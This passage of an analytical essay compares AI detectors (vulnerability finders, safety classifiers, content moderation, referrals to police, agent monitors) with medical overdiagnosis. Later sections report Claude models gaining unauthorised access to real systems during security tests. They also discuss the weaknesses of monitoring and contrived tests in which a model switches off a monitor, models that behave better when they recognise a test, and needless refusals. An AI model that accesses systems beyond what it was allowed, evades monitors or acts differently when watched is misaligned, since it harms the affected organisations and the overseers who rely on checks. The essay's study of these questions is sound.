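Garrity notes that 1.3% is close to the rate of 1.4% for all vulnerabilities in the same half-year, and concludes that AI-found flaws don't seem more likely than others to attract attackers. His reading is reasonable, but the two percentages measure different things. Attackers have used 1.3% of a fixed set of AI-found flaws, whereas the 1.4% is the number of flaws added to the catalogue during the half-year, including old ones, divided by the number of CVEs published in that period.

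About 23% of the flaws entering the catalogue had evidence of exploitation on or before the day their CVE was published. Attackers probably found many of these flaws before defenders did, so a defender's AI tool had little chance of being credited with the discovery. Excluding these flaws lowers the general figure to about 1.1%.

A 1.3% exploitation rate does not by itself prove that AI tools overdiagnose, because the rate has been similar for years for vulnerabilities found by human researchers. Attackers have never used more than a small share of published vulnerabilities, including severe ones. According to Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks exploitation, attackers use about 2.7% of critical vulnerabilities and 0.92% of those rated high within 90 days of publication. If Glasswing's 1,094 confirmed high or critical findings followed the same pattern, catalogues would record attacks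 on between 10 and 30 of them in that time.

### More vulnerabilities, but not as many more attacks

By mid-November 2026, the number of vulnerabilities published that year was more than double the total for 2025. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025.

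Known exploitation has grown much more slowly in several datasets. The table includes figures from Cisco's research unit Talos, reported by Hinton (2026) in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, and from the security company Rapid7 (2026).

| Source | Comparison | Published vulnerabilities | Newly known exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, in Garrity | First half of 2026 with the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10% |
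| Talos, in Hinton | 2026 with a year earlier | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Rapid7 | Second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025 | High and critical only: up 100% | Roughly steady, at 40 |

Microsoft's monthly updates show an even wider gap. Before June, the company published about 100 advisories a month. It published 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Three of the September advisories and one of the October advisories were for flaws that attackers had already used.

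Google's count of exploited vulnerabilities is less reassuring. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that the company's analysts counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds.

This looks a little like South Korea's thyroid data, where findings rose sharply while deaths hardly changed. Garrity calculates the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit and finds that it is falling. Zero Day Clock doesn't calculate that share, and labels its charts "Two counts, never one ratio," because the organisation behind CVE numbers has allowed many more companies to issue them. The count of vulnerabilities therefore grew partly because more people could file records, which doesn't affect how active attackers are.

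Suppose 1,000 flaws receive CVE numbers one year and attackers use 20 of them. The next year, the total rises to 2,000 because software companies start numbering flaws that they used to fix without telling anyone, and attackers still use 20. The exploited share falls from 2% to 1%, although nobody is safer and no detector has become worse.

Even without new rules, the count depends on how people divide up flaws. Jericho (2026), in *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean*, complains that MITRE, the organisation that runs the register, has no policy on whether a disclosure describes one vulnerability or two. Some researchers also "farm" several CVE numbers for the same flaw. To avoid such noise, the research group Epoch AI analyses only CVEs from 21 notable organisations.

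Garrity's data suggest that the wider numbering of flaws also affected the count of exploited ones, although according to Zero Day Clock it did not. Garrity links a jump in exploited CVEs from 2024 to companies that began issuing many more numbers for flaws in WordPress plugins. The count also depends on who monitors the attacks. VulnCheck runs real vulnerable computers as bait, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attackers use 61 newly catalogued flaws on them, only 12 of which were in CISA's catalogue.

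The two counts also describe different sets of flaws. Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026) found that, as of mid-2026, 46% of the vulnerabilities actively exploited that year dated from 2025 or earlier. Dividing the number of flaws exploited in 2026 by the number discovered in 2026 therefore compares many old flaws with mostly new ones.

Talos expects the surge in discoveries to level off once AI tools have worked through the old code. Cancer screening shows a similar initial surge, because the first round finds tumours that have accumulated over years. If the number of new CVEs falls in 2028, the share that attackers exploit could rise again even if their behaviour doesn't change.

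### Does a low exploitation rate prove overdiagnosis?

VulnCheck's data include no recorded attacks on 98.7% of the AI-found vulnerabilities. This would show that most of the findings were overdiagnosis only if the catalogues record most attacks, attackers won't use the remaining flaws later, and attackers would have left those flaws alone even if nobody had found and fixed them.

The catalogues certainly miss attacks. Zero Day Clock uses data from honeypots, decoy systems that record attempts to break in. These have recorded attempts to exploit only a quarter of the catalogued vulnerabilities. The share is 45% for network devices, 2% for operating systems and zero for Apple's products. Other sources fill some of these gaps, but careful spies may go undetected.

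Still, the gaps in the catalogues would have to be very large to change the conclusion on their own. For attackers to have secretly used more than half of the 1,061 flaws, the catalogues would have to record fewer than one in every 38 exploited flaws.

Short follow-up is also a serious weakness of VulnCheck's count, which found two exploited flaws in 442 when Glasswing had been running for only seven months. *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (Schneier, 2024) quotes a finding by the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that attackers have the most success with a vulnerability in the two years after its disclosure.

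For flaws that entered VulnCheck's catalogue in the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days. Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 CVEs in the first eight months of the year. Comparing that count with VulnCheck's total for mid-November suggests that about 40% of the year's CVEs had been public for less than 80 days by then.

If the catalogues list only a quarter of exploited flaws, and three times as many flaws are eventually exploited as have been so far, the rate rises from 1.3% to about 16%. The quarter and the threefold increase are both guesses. Even at that rate, attackers would never exploit about five out of six of these vulnerabilities, so the first two assumptions can be quite wrong without changing the conclusion.

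The third assumption weakens it more. Most of these flaws became public because somebody reported them to the people who could fix them. Suppose developers fix 1,000 flaws and attackers use 13 anyway. The finder prevented 287 exploitations if attackers would have used 300 had nobody looked, and none if they would have used the same 13. The catalogue would list 13 exploited flaws in both cases.

Attackers' behavior after a flaw is published provides some indirect evidence. Many users install patches late, and a published advisory shows attackers where to look. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, told The Record that attackers may now find it easier to turn published fixes into attacks with AI than to discover new flaws. Attackers still ignore most fixed flaws, which suggests that a large share were never very attractive. But a flaw that only one attacker knows about is more useful than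 one that everyone is patching, so ignoring a flaw after publication doesn't show that attackers would have ignored it while it was secret.

Publication can also raise the number of exploited flaws. Attackers may have learned about some of the 14 exploited flaws from the advisories, and they might not have used those flaws if nobody had found them.

The 1,061 flaws also aren't typical of everything AI tools find. Someone had to judge that each one merited a CVE number, and most of curl's 45 reports did not receive one. The share that could never hurt anyone is probably much higher among raw findings than among published vulnerabilities. From this evidence, I conclude only that overdiagnosis is likely to be common among minor findings and that its extent among serious ones is unknown.

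### Are software flaws too unlike tumours?

One objection to comparing software flaws with tumours is that fixing a flaw protects every copy of the program, whereas removing a tumour helps one patient. Anthropic makes a similar point about the partners in Glasswing, whose software serves billions of people. One flaw Anthropic found, in an encryption library called wolfSSL that is on billions of devices, would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake bank website.

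Because one fix can protect many users, more overdiagnosis may be acceptable in software than in medicine. At VulnCheck's rate, developers fix about 76 AI-found vulnerabilities for each one that attackers are known to use. That may be well worth doing if a fix takes a few hours and an attack could reach thousands of companies, whereas 75 unnecessary operations for each useful one would be terrible. But having many users doesn't make the other 75 flaws dangerous, and a fix protects only those who install it.

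Another objection is that a flaw that looks harmless by itself may be part of a serious attack when combined with another. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, lists "vulnerability-chaining" among the concerns for maintainers. An attacker might use a minor flaw to get into a computer and a second flaw to take control of it. The Linux exploits that Zhang describes would fit the second step, because they only work for someone who can already run programs on the machine.

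Suppose a program has ten flaws that let an attacker in and two that let an attacker who is already inside take control. Pairing them gives 20 possible chains, and fixing the two control flaws breaks them all. Whether the ten entry flaws were overdiagnosed then depends on what else the developers fixed, so evaluators can't tell by examining each flaw alone. Overdiagnosis of tumours also depends on circumstances, so the concept still applies to software, but evaluators may have to apply it to a whole program instead of counting harmless flaws one at a time.

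AI may also make dormant flaws dangerous. In *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches argues that a product can pass every security check and later become exploitable without being changed, because cheap AI agents can now find flaws that used to require an expert. He puts the cost at around $100 per attempt. He also expects automated attacks to become so constant that no one will be able to count separate exploitations. If so, past exploitation rates are a poor guide to how many of the remaining flaws will be exploited, and catalogues of exploited flaws will become less useful.

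The evidence so far is mixed. Mayoral-Vilches, who works for a company that develops AI for cybersecurity, cites a median time to exploit that fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. VulnCheck's median from publication to known exploitation was 120 days in 2025 and then fell to 80. Part of the difference may come from what each source counts as exploitation. The older figures are also doubtful. In *Zero Day Clock*, Jericho (2026) criticises an earlier version of Zero Day Clock, whose data started in 2018, and notes that almost nobody was tracking exploited vulnerabilities that year.

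Garrity found that about 200 of the CVEs published in the first half of 2026 were known to have been attacked within 31 days, much the same as in 2024 and 2025. If cheap AI attackers were already using large numbers of dormant flaws, that count should have risen along with the number of CVEs. It could still rise quickly. A vulnerability that was harmless last year may not stay harmless, so any estimate of overdiagnosis needs to come with its assumptions about future attackers.

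Unlike a tumour, a criminal who is trying to break into a company can choose another way in if developers close the first. The steady number of early attacks is consistent with attackers who have limited time and pick a few good flaws from a growing supply. In that case, fixing a flaw they were about to use might not reduce the number of break-ins, even if the repair was correct and timely. This is a problem for evaluations that count exploited flaws as the harm, because the outcome that matters is the break-in.

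### Data that would separate prevention from overdiagnosis

More counts of findings and patches won't settle how much harm AI vulnerability finders prevent. The two explanations do predict different things, though, and researchers could look for them:

| Evidence | If the fixes prevented many attacks | If most findings were overdiagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that are known to the finder but still waiting for a fix | Attackers start using many of them | Attackers use hardly any |
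| Computers that have not installed the fixes | Attackers get in through these flaws much more often than on updated computers | There is little difference |
| Old network records, searched again once a flaw is known | Some contain traces of earlier attacks | Almost none do |
| Break-ins among everyone who runs the software | The number falls | The number stays the same |

Anthropic's backlog could supply the first kind of evidence. In November, its ledger had 7,349 entries, each with a date and a cryptographic fingerprint that commits Anthropic to the details of a finding before it reveals them. Once the details are public, outsiders can check whether attackers used the flaw while it was in the backlog. These flaws resemble tumours under active surveillance, although nobody left them unfixed for the sake of research. Anthropic and its partner firms prioritise severe findings, so the flaws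 that stay in the backlog longest may be less severe than average.

The curl project may provide another test by accident. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report vulnerabilities of low or medium severity in public, instead of keeping them private until a fix is ready (Stenberg, 2026). Attackers can read these reports, so if they don't exploit the flaws, that will be good evidence that most of the flaws were harmless, at least in curl.

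Researchers would need to know when the finder discovered each flaw, when developers released a fix and when users installed it. They would also need to follow every flaw for the same length of time, preferably at least two years, and count CVEs under one set of numbering rules. They would need to be especially careful when comparing updated and unpatched computers, because companies that install patches quickly probably have better security in other ways.

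Even perfect records of this kind would mostly show which flaws attackers used. Attackers can switch from one flaw to another, so only the last row of the table measures whether people suffered fewer break-ins. The public data on Glasswing, the GitHub pilot and curl do not include that measure.

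## What flags from safety classifiers and monitors show

When a classifier blocks someone's request for help with making a poison, the developer usually doesn't learn what that person did next, so there is no list of attacks to compare with the flagged requests. Researchers can make that comparison for software flaws, because attackers often leave traces when they exploit one.

### How developers score a classifier

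A safety classifier typically gives each message a score, and its developers choose a threshold above which it blocks the message. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones. To compare two classifiers fairly, developers fix the share of harmless messages that each one blocks, say at one in 200, and measure the share of harmful messages that each one catches. They get both rates from a test set of messages that people or other models have labelled as harmful or harmless.

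This is a sensible way to choose between classifiers, but the labels describe messages, and the harm depends on what people do. Blocking a harmful request prevents an injury only if the person would have acted on the answer, had no other source of equally good help, and didn't get the answer anyway by rewording the request. In the simplest case, where each such person would cause one injury:

injuries prevented = correct blocks × share who would have acted × share of those with no other source × share of those whom the block stopped

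Suppose a classifier correctly blocks 10,000 requests. If 1% of the people would have acted on the answer, 20% of those had no other source, and the block stopped half of that group, it prevented ten injuries. If only 0.1% would have acted, 5% of those had no other source, and the block again stopped half, the expected number is 0.25. The catch rate and the rate of wrong flags could be the same in both cases. These shares are invented, and a labelled test set contains no information about the real ones. Human uplift trials, which compare what people can do with and without AI help, could at least narrow down how much the answers matter.

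The shares must also vary widely between kinds of request. Instructions for picking a lock are easy to find elsewhere. Few people who ask about biological weapons would ever build one, but a single prevented attack could justify years of blocking.

### Judges that overstate harm

People can't read every answer in a large test, so developers usually have another language model judge which answers are unsafe. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much the result depends on this judge and its instructions. They took five well-known benchmarks, each with its own harmful requests and scoring method. Thirteen open-source models answered every request once, and all five scoring methods rated the same answers.

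All five benchmarks draw their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI companies, so one might expect them to roughly agree. The table shows how they rated the answers to one set of requests from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark.

| Scoring method | What makes an answer unsafe | Answers rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | It gives some kind of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | It is specific and convincing, and not a refusal | About 45% |
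| HarmEval | It raises an ethical concern | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | It largely complies with a request that breaks policy | About 29% |
| JailbreakBench | It contains specific harmful details | About 12% |

The strictest method finds eight times as many unsafe answers as the most lenient one in the same text. As with a widened definition of disease, changing the threshold adds cases without any additional harm to anyone. An answer that JailbreakBench rates unsafe is probably closer to something a criminal could use, but the judge only read the answer and did not test whether it could be used.

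Khan and Hadfield-Menell also cite earlier work on judges' errors. Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that judges overestimate the success rate of attacks on models by a factor of three to four, depending on the model. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found that just starting an answer with an apology could shift a judge's preferences by up to 98%.

A defence looks more useful when the judge overstates how often attacks succeed. Suppose a judge counts 40 successes in 100 attacks without a classifier and 4 with it, so the classifier seems to prevent 36 harmful answers. If both counts are too high by the same factor, somewhere between three and four, the real figure is between 9 and 12. The classifier still stops 90% of the attacks that would have succeeded, so the error inflates the absolute improvement but not the relative one.

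Model rankings are more stable at the extremes than in the middle. The safest model in the study stayed in the top three under every combination of requests and scoring methods that distinguished between the models, while one model adapted for finance ranged across nine of the 13 places. Agreement also depends on the kind of harm. Rankings for fraud correlated at 0.84 between benchmarks, but rankings for privacy, where it is less clear what counts as harm, correlated at only 0.29. The 13 models are fairly small and the judges are no longer new. Better judges may agree more often, but somebody would still have to decide how much detail is too much.

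### Needless refusals

If a judge counts nearly any answer as unsafe, a model can score well by refusing nearly everything. Developers therefore also test for needless refusals, using harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. These tests also give inconsistent results. According to a 2025 paper by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, cited by Khan and Hadfield-Menell, the same model's refusal rate ranged from 13% to 58% across such benchmarks.

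The designers picked requests that a crude classifier would get wrong, and most real requests look nothing like them. The 13% and 58% figures therefore don't measure how often the model refuses requests in ordinary use. That rate is probably much lower, but even at 0.5%, a million harmless messages a day would produce 5,000 needless refusals a day.

Developers knowingly accept some refusals that are needless for most of the people who receive them. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that ChatGPT will withhold practical details about weapons from users it classifies as under 18, even if they show no sign of violent intent. A benchmark might score such a refusal as an error or as correct behaviour, depending on whether its designers knew about the policy.

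### What content moderators learned to count

Social media companies have run automated detectors on user content for much longer than chatbot companies have, and they publish two very different kinds of figure. One is the proactive rate, the share of removed content that the company found before any user reported it. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them.

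This 92% leaves out every scam ad that neither Meta nor its users caught, so it is not a sensitivity. Suppose 1,000 scam ads are running. Meta finds 460 and users report another 40, so the proactive rate is 92% and 500 ads are still up. If Meta then makes reporting easier and users report 240 ads instead of 40, the proactive rate falls to 66%, even though moderation has improved and only 300 ads are still up.

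Many people who lose money to a scam don't realise it until days later, so an ad caught "proactively", before anyone reported it, may already have done most of its damage. This is close to the problem with sepsis alerts, whose apparent lead depends on which event it is measured against.

The other figure is prevalence, the share of all content views that go to content that breaks the rules. Meta estimates it by having reviewers label a sample of what users see. Because the sample doesn't depend on what the detector flagged, it includes violations the detector missed, which makes prevalence the closest thing these companies have to a mortality rate. But it still measures exposure, so a bystander's view of a bullying post counts the same as a view by the child it is about.

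Measured prevalence also depends on who labels the content. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta attributes this to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work. It also says it will start using AI to help measure prevalence. If that AI missed some of the same material as the AI that removes content, that material would be missing from both the prevalence and removal figures.

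### Meta's cut in automated enforcement

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop using automated systems to look for less serious violations and would wait for users to report them instead. It kept automated detection for the most serious violations, such as terrorism and child abuse. It also loosened some of its rules. The change is a rough experiment in partly switching off a very large detector.

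Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* puts the reduction at more than 75% on a weekly basis. Part of this reduction comes from removing fewer posts, which lowers the number of mistakes even if accuracy stays the same. A company that removes a million posts with 90% accuracy makes 100,000 mistakes. If it removes half as many posts with the same accuracy, it makes 50,000.

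By the third quarter of 2025, Meta was publishing its precision, the share of removals that were correct. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, and Meta mistakenly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all pieces of content. At that upper limit, Meta would wrongly remove 100 million of every 100 billion posts.

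Each of these reports describes prevalence as largely unchanged in most areas. If that is right, much of the abandoned enforcement had been removing things that were harmless or that hardly anybody saw. But some of the change in rules would lower prevalence by itself, because a post that no longer breaks a rule no longer counts. Violent and graphic content on Facebook was also a large exception:

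| Period | Share of Facebook views |
|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 0.09% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% |

The first two rows come from Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* and the last two from Meta. Prevalence more than doubled in a year, which is easy to miss in reports that compare each quarter with the one before.

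Meta attributed the first increase to users sharing more of this material and to its own efforts to make fewer mistakes, the second-quarter increase to changes it had made, and the third-quarter increase largely to reviewer training. So nobody outside the company can tell how much of the rise was real. The fall at the end of the year is more informative because Meta attributes it to adjustments to its proactive detection. If Meta is right, automated detection reduces the amount of violence people see, in this case by about a fifth. But there was no comparison group, and the figures don't show whether anybody was better off for seeing less violence.

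### The Tumbler Ridge account

In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, OpenAI's head of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that the company's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account in June 2025 and human reviewers then checked it. The company banned the account for breaking its rules but did not tell the police, because the reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports Canadian police allegations that, about eight months later, the 18-year-old behind the account killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life.

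This case would count as a success on a classifier benchmark, because the system flagged a real violation, people confirmed it, and the company acted on it eight months before the attack. But the company's action could not have prevented a shooting, and it didn't keep the user off ChatGPT. After police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

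British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026. The headline of Rochefort (2026), *Un seul appel aurait suffi*, quotes the claim that a single call would have been enough. For that to be true, the police would have had to identify the user, find legal grounds to act, and choose a measure that was still having an effect eight months later, such as taking away weapons or arranging treatment. They might also have read the same messages and agreed with OpenAI's reviewers that nothing was imminent.

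On the other hand, a referral would have given police eight months to visit the person, and police may know things about someone that OpenAI doesn't. It would have created a chance to intervene that the ban did not. How good that chance was is hard to judge from outside, partly because OpenAI would not give the province the conversations, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*.

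O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since loosened its criteria and would now refer the same account. This offers only limited reassurance, because people know about the account from what its owner went on to do, and almost any criteria can be adjusted to include one known case. To judge a threshold, we would need to know how many other accounts looked similar in June 2025 and what became of their owners.

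### What a lower threshold would cost

Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 50 of whom will attempt a serious attack in the next year. The table uses invented figures to compare two thresholds for reporting users to the police.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers referred | 10 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Other users referred | 500 | 50,000 |
| Referrals that concern a future attacker | 2% | 0.06% |

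The loose threshold leads to reports on 20 more attackers and 49,500 more people who were never going to attack anyone. If the police can stop a quarter of the attackers reported to them, they would prevent five more attacks, with 9,900 needless referrals for each. Some people would accept that many referrals to prevent a mass shooting. But the police would have about 100 times as many reports to read, so they would probably stop a smaller share of the attackers, and the loose threshold might even prevent fewer attacks than the strict one.

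OpenAI's policy seems closer to the strict column. *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes four stages. Automated systems flag accounts or conversations, trained staff review them in context, more serious cases get a deeper investigation, and the company notifies police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time.

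In late October OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals between July and September, and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo points out that this number is of little use because OpenAI gave no figure for earlier quarters, no count of the users or conversations behind the referrals, and no count of arrests or charges. An increase in the next quarter could mean more danger, better detection or a lower threshold.

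The company did link to two news stories. In one, the authorities accused a Brazilian farmer of spending two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and then went home with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that investigators received only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies.

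The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have put a man in jail for something he would never have done. He disputes that he was a danger, but nobody will find out because the authorities stepped in. Similarly, once a surgeon removes a small tumour, nobody can find out whether it would have caused harm.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027 but has not listed the measures it will contain. As a milder response, ChatGPT will also be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Ending a chat might give an angry person time to calm down or send them to another chatbot that nobody monitors, and the number of chats ended will be the same in both cases.

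Counts of child-safety reports need the same caution, although they are much larger. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. Meta's apps sent over 2.6 million in the last quarter of 2025. Of these, more than two million concerned shared images and videos, and over 660,000 concerned inappropriate interactions with children, a category that includes children in apparent imminent danger. Meta's breakdown by type helps readers see which reports might lead to a rescue, but it doesn't show how many did.

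### Rating influence operations by their reach

Companies also ban accounts that belong to covert influence operations, in which somebody tries to sway public opinion while hiding who they are. Investigators could count the accounts they close, but an operation with thousands of accounts may have no real readers. In 2020 Ben Nimmo, who investigates such operations, proposed the Breakout Scale, which rates them by how far they spread:

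| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several platforms or several communities, but not both |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people who repeat it |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

The scale separates an operation's effort from its effect. None of the five operations described in OpenAI's first report on influence operations, in May 2024, rated higher than 2. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) makes a similar distinction in words. It describes an elaborate operation built around a fake think tank, with a website of copied academic work and an index that flattered Russia. The operation seems to have reached relatively small audiences, though it might have looked like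 a major threat if judged by the number of accounts or the quality of the disguise.

A low rating is ambiguous, though, because the company may have stopped the operation early, or the operation may have been one that would have failed anyway. Meta says that it disrupted an Iranian operation in late 2025 before the operation had time to build an authentic audience, which assumes that the operation would have built one. It had begun that summer, so it had already had some months to do so.

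One could check this by looking at operations that people discovered late. Early bans probably prevent little if most of those operations also stayed in the lowest categories after years of work, but they are very valuable if many reached newspapers and politicians. Reach is also only a surrogate for influence, because someone can see a post and ignore it.

### What a quiet monitor proves

Monitoring AI agents poses a different difficulty because confirmed serious incidents are so rare that almost all the evidence consists of searches that found nothing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for such incidents. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan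 missed a set of transcripts, and in August, while gathering material for the evaluation group METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set, dating from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

This is good evidence that such incidents are rare in those transcripts, but it doesn't show how many the search would miss. A search that catches half of all incidents would have a 6% chance of finding all four known cases. The four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they may resemble each other more than they resemble an incident nobody has thought of. The first stage of the search would have filtered out an agent that did damage without going online.

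The search also came after the harm, so it couldn't have stopped the January incident, which happened about seven months earlier. It did let Anthropic notify the affected organisations, and it could help prevent a repeat.

How much a lack of alarms should reassure us depends on the monitor's sensitivity. Suppose we initially think there is a 10% chance that a company's models are seriously misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. The monitor finds nothing, and for simplicity, we assume it never raises false alarms. If it would have caught the problem 95% of the time, the chance of misalignment falls to about 0.6%, but if it would have caught it only half the time, the chance is still about 5%.

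Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. Monitoring is only one part of the argument, which also relies on the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that severe misalignment that is both hidden and pervasive is very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, the report considers safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

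In October, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the limits of what the models can do rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

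In medical terms, the patients are well mostly because the disease is still mild, so their good health is little evidence that the screening programme works. If the reviewers are right, the monitor could keep looking just as good until more capable models made its weaknesses matter.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the monitors. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

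### Do contrived tests overdiagnose scheming?

Researchers need examples of bad behaviour to measure a monitor's sensitivity. Real cases are scarce, so they build artificial situations that give a model a reason to misbehave. For example, they may give it a goal and then let it discover that someone plans to replace it. Many people also treat the results as evidence that the models are scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that conflict with their developers' intentions.

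In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) argue that research on scheming risks repeating the mistakes of researchers who tried to teach apes human language in the 1970s. They say those researchers were too quick to see human traits in the animals, relied heavily on anecdotes and had no strong theory of what they were testing.

If a prompt tells a model to achieve its goal at any cost and the model switches off a monitor, it may only be following the instruction. In that case, calling the behaviour scheming is a false positive in screening terms, because there was no scheming to find. This comparison with screening is ours and does not appear in the paper. Researchers can check for this error by running the test again without the instruction.

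Alternatively, the model may really be scheming, but only in a situation that would never arise outside the test. That would be overdiagnosis. Rerunning the test can't show whether this is the case, because it depends on how people will use the model.

Researchers who defend the tests reply that early signs of scheming are useful even if today's models would never scheme in ordinary use. Laboratory cases let people study how the behaviour arises and whether a monitor detects it, before a more capable model can do serious damage. This is a reasonable argument for running the tests, but not for using them to estimate how common scheming is, just as a hospital couldn't estimate the rate of cancer from tumours that researchers had implanted in mice.

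The incidents in Anthropic's assessment complicate both positions. In contrived tests, the testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration mistake left it connected to the real internet, and it got into real systems. Behaviour in an artificial test can therefore do harm outside it. But a monitor that flagged these transcripts as scheming would have misidentified the cause of a real danger, because a model that believes it is attacking a practice target isn't scheming.

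Contrived tests can also understate problems. One limitation Anthropic lists for its risk report is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If models behave better when they recognise a test, the test could miss a tendency that appears in real use.

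## The harm done by acting on findings

Most of the harm from overdiagnosis comes from what people do in response to the finding. Overtreatment is acting on a finding that needed no action, such as operating on a tumour that would never have caused symptoms. The surgery carries the same risks whether or not the tumour was dangerous, but it benefits only the patients who needed it.

AI detectors also trigger actions that cause harm. Developers rewrite code that other code depends on, a classifier blocks a harmless request, or staff close somebody's account. A detector does good overall only if it prevents more harm than these actions cause.

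### Side effects of prostate cancer treatment

The PSA test measures the blood level of a protein that prostate cancer can raise. *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 162,236 men aged 55 to 69 in eight countries either to repeated invitations for the test or to no invitation. After a median of 23 years, prostate cancer had killed 13% fewer men in the invited group, a difference of 2.2 deaths per 1,000 men. The chest x-rays in the Mayo trial had not reduced deaths from the disease they screened for.

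It also led to many more diagnoses. Sensible Medicine's *The PSA Screening Test and Humility* reports 27 extra diagnoses per 1,000 men, or about 12 for each death prevented. Monique Roobol estimates in Urology Times' *ERSPC 23-year data reinforce need for risk-based PSA screening* (2025) that about half of the extra diagnoses are overdiagnosis, which would mean roughly six overdiagnosed men per death prevented. At 16 years there were 18 extra diagnoses per death prevented. The ratio falls over time because screening finds tumours early in the trial, but the deaths it prevents would have come much later.

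The trial was too small to show a difference of 2.2 per 1,000 in overall deaths. About half of its 162,000 men died, and with that many deaths, chance alone can easily produce a larger gap between the groups. Sensible Medicine argues that screening didn't prolong life, since about 49% of the men in each group died of other causes and the overall mortality curves were identical, but those results don't rule out a difference of that size.

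In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to 23 year follow up data*, Derek Rosario, a urologist who advises the UK's screening committee, criticises the main results for counting diagnoses and deaths but not side effects. A British trial called ProtecT fills part of this gap. *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment*, by Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues, reports on 1,643 men whose cancer was found through PSA testing. The trial randomly assigned them to surgery, radiotherapy or active monitoring, which meant regular tests and treatment only if it became necessary.

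| Problem | Surgery | Radiotherapy | Active monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wears pads for leaking urine, years 7 to 12 | 18–24% | 3–8% | 9–11% |
| No erections firm enough for intercourse, year 7 | 82% | 73% | 70% |
| Leaks faeces, year 12 | 6% | 12% | 6% |

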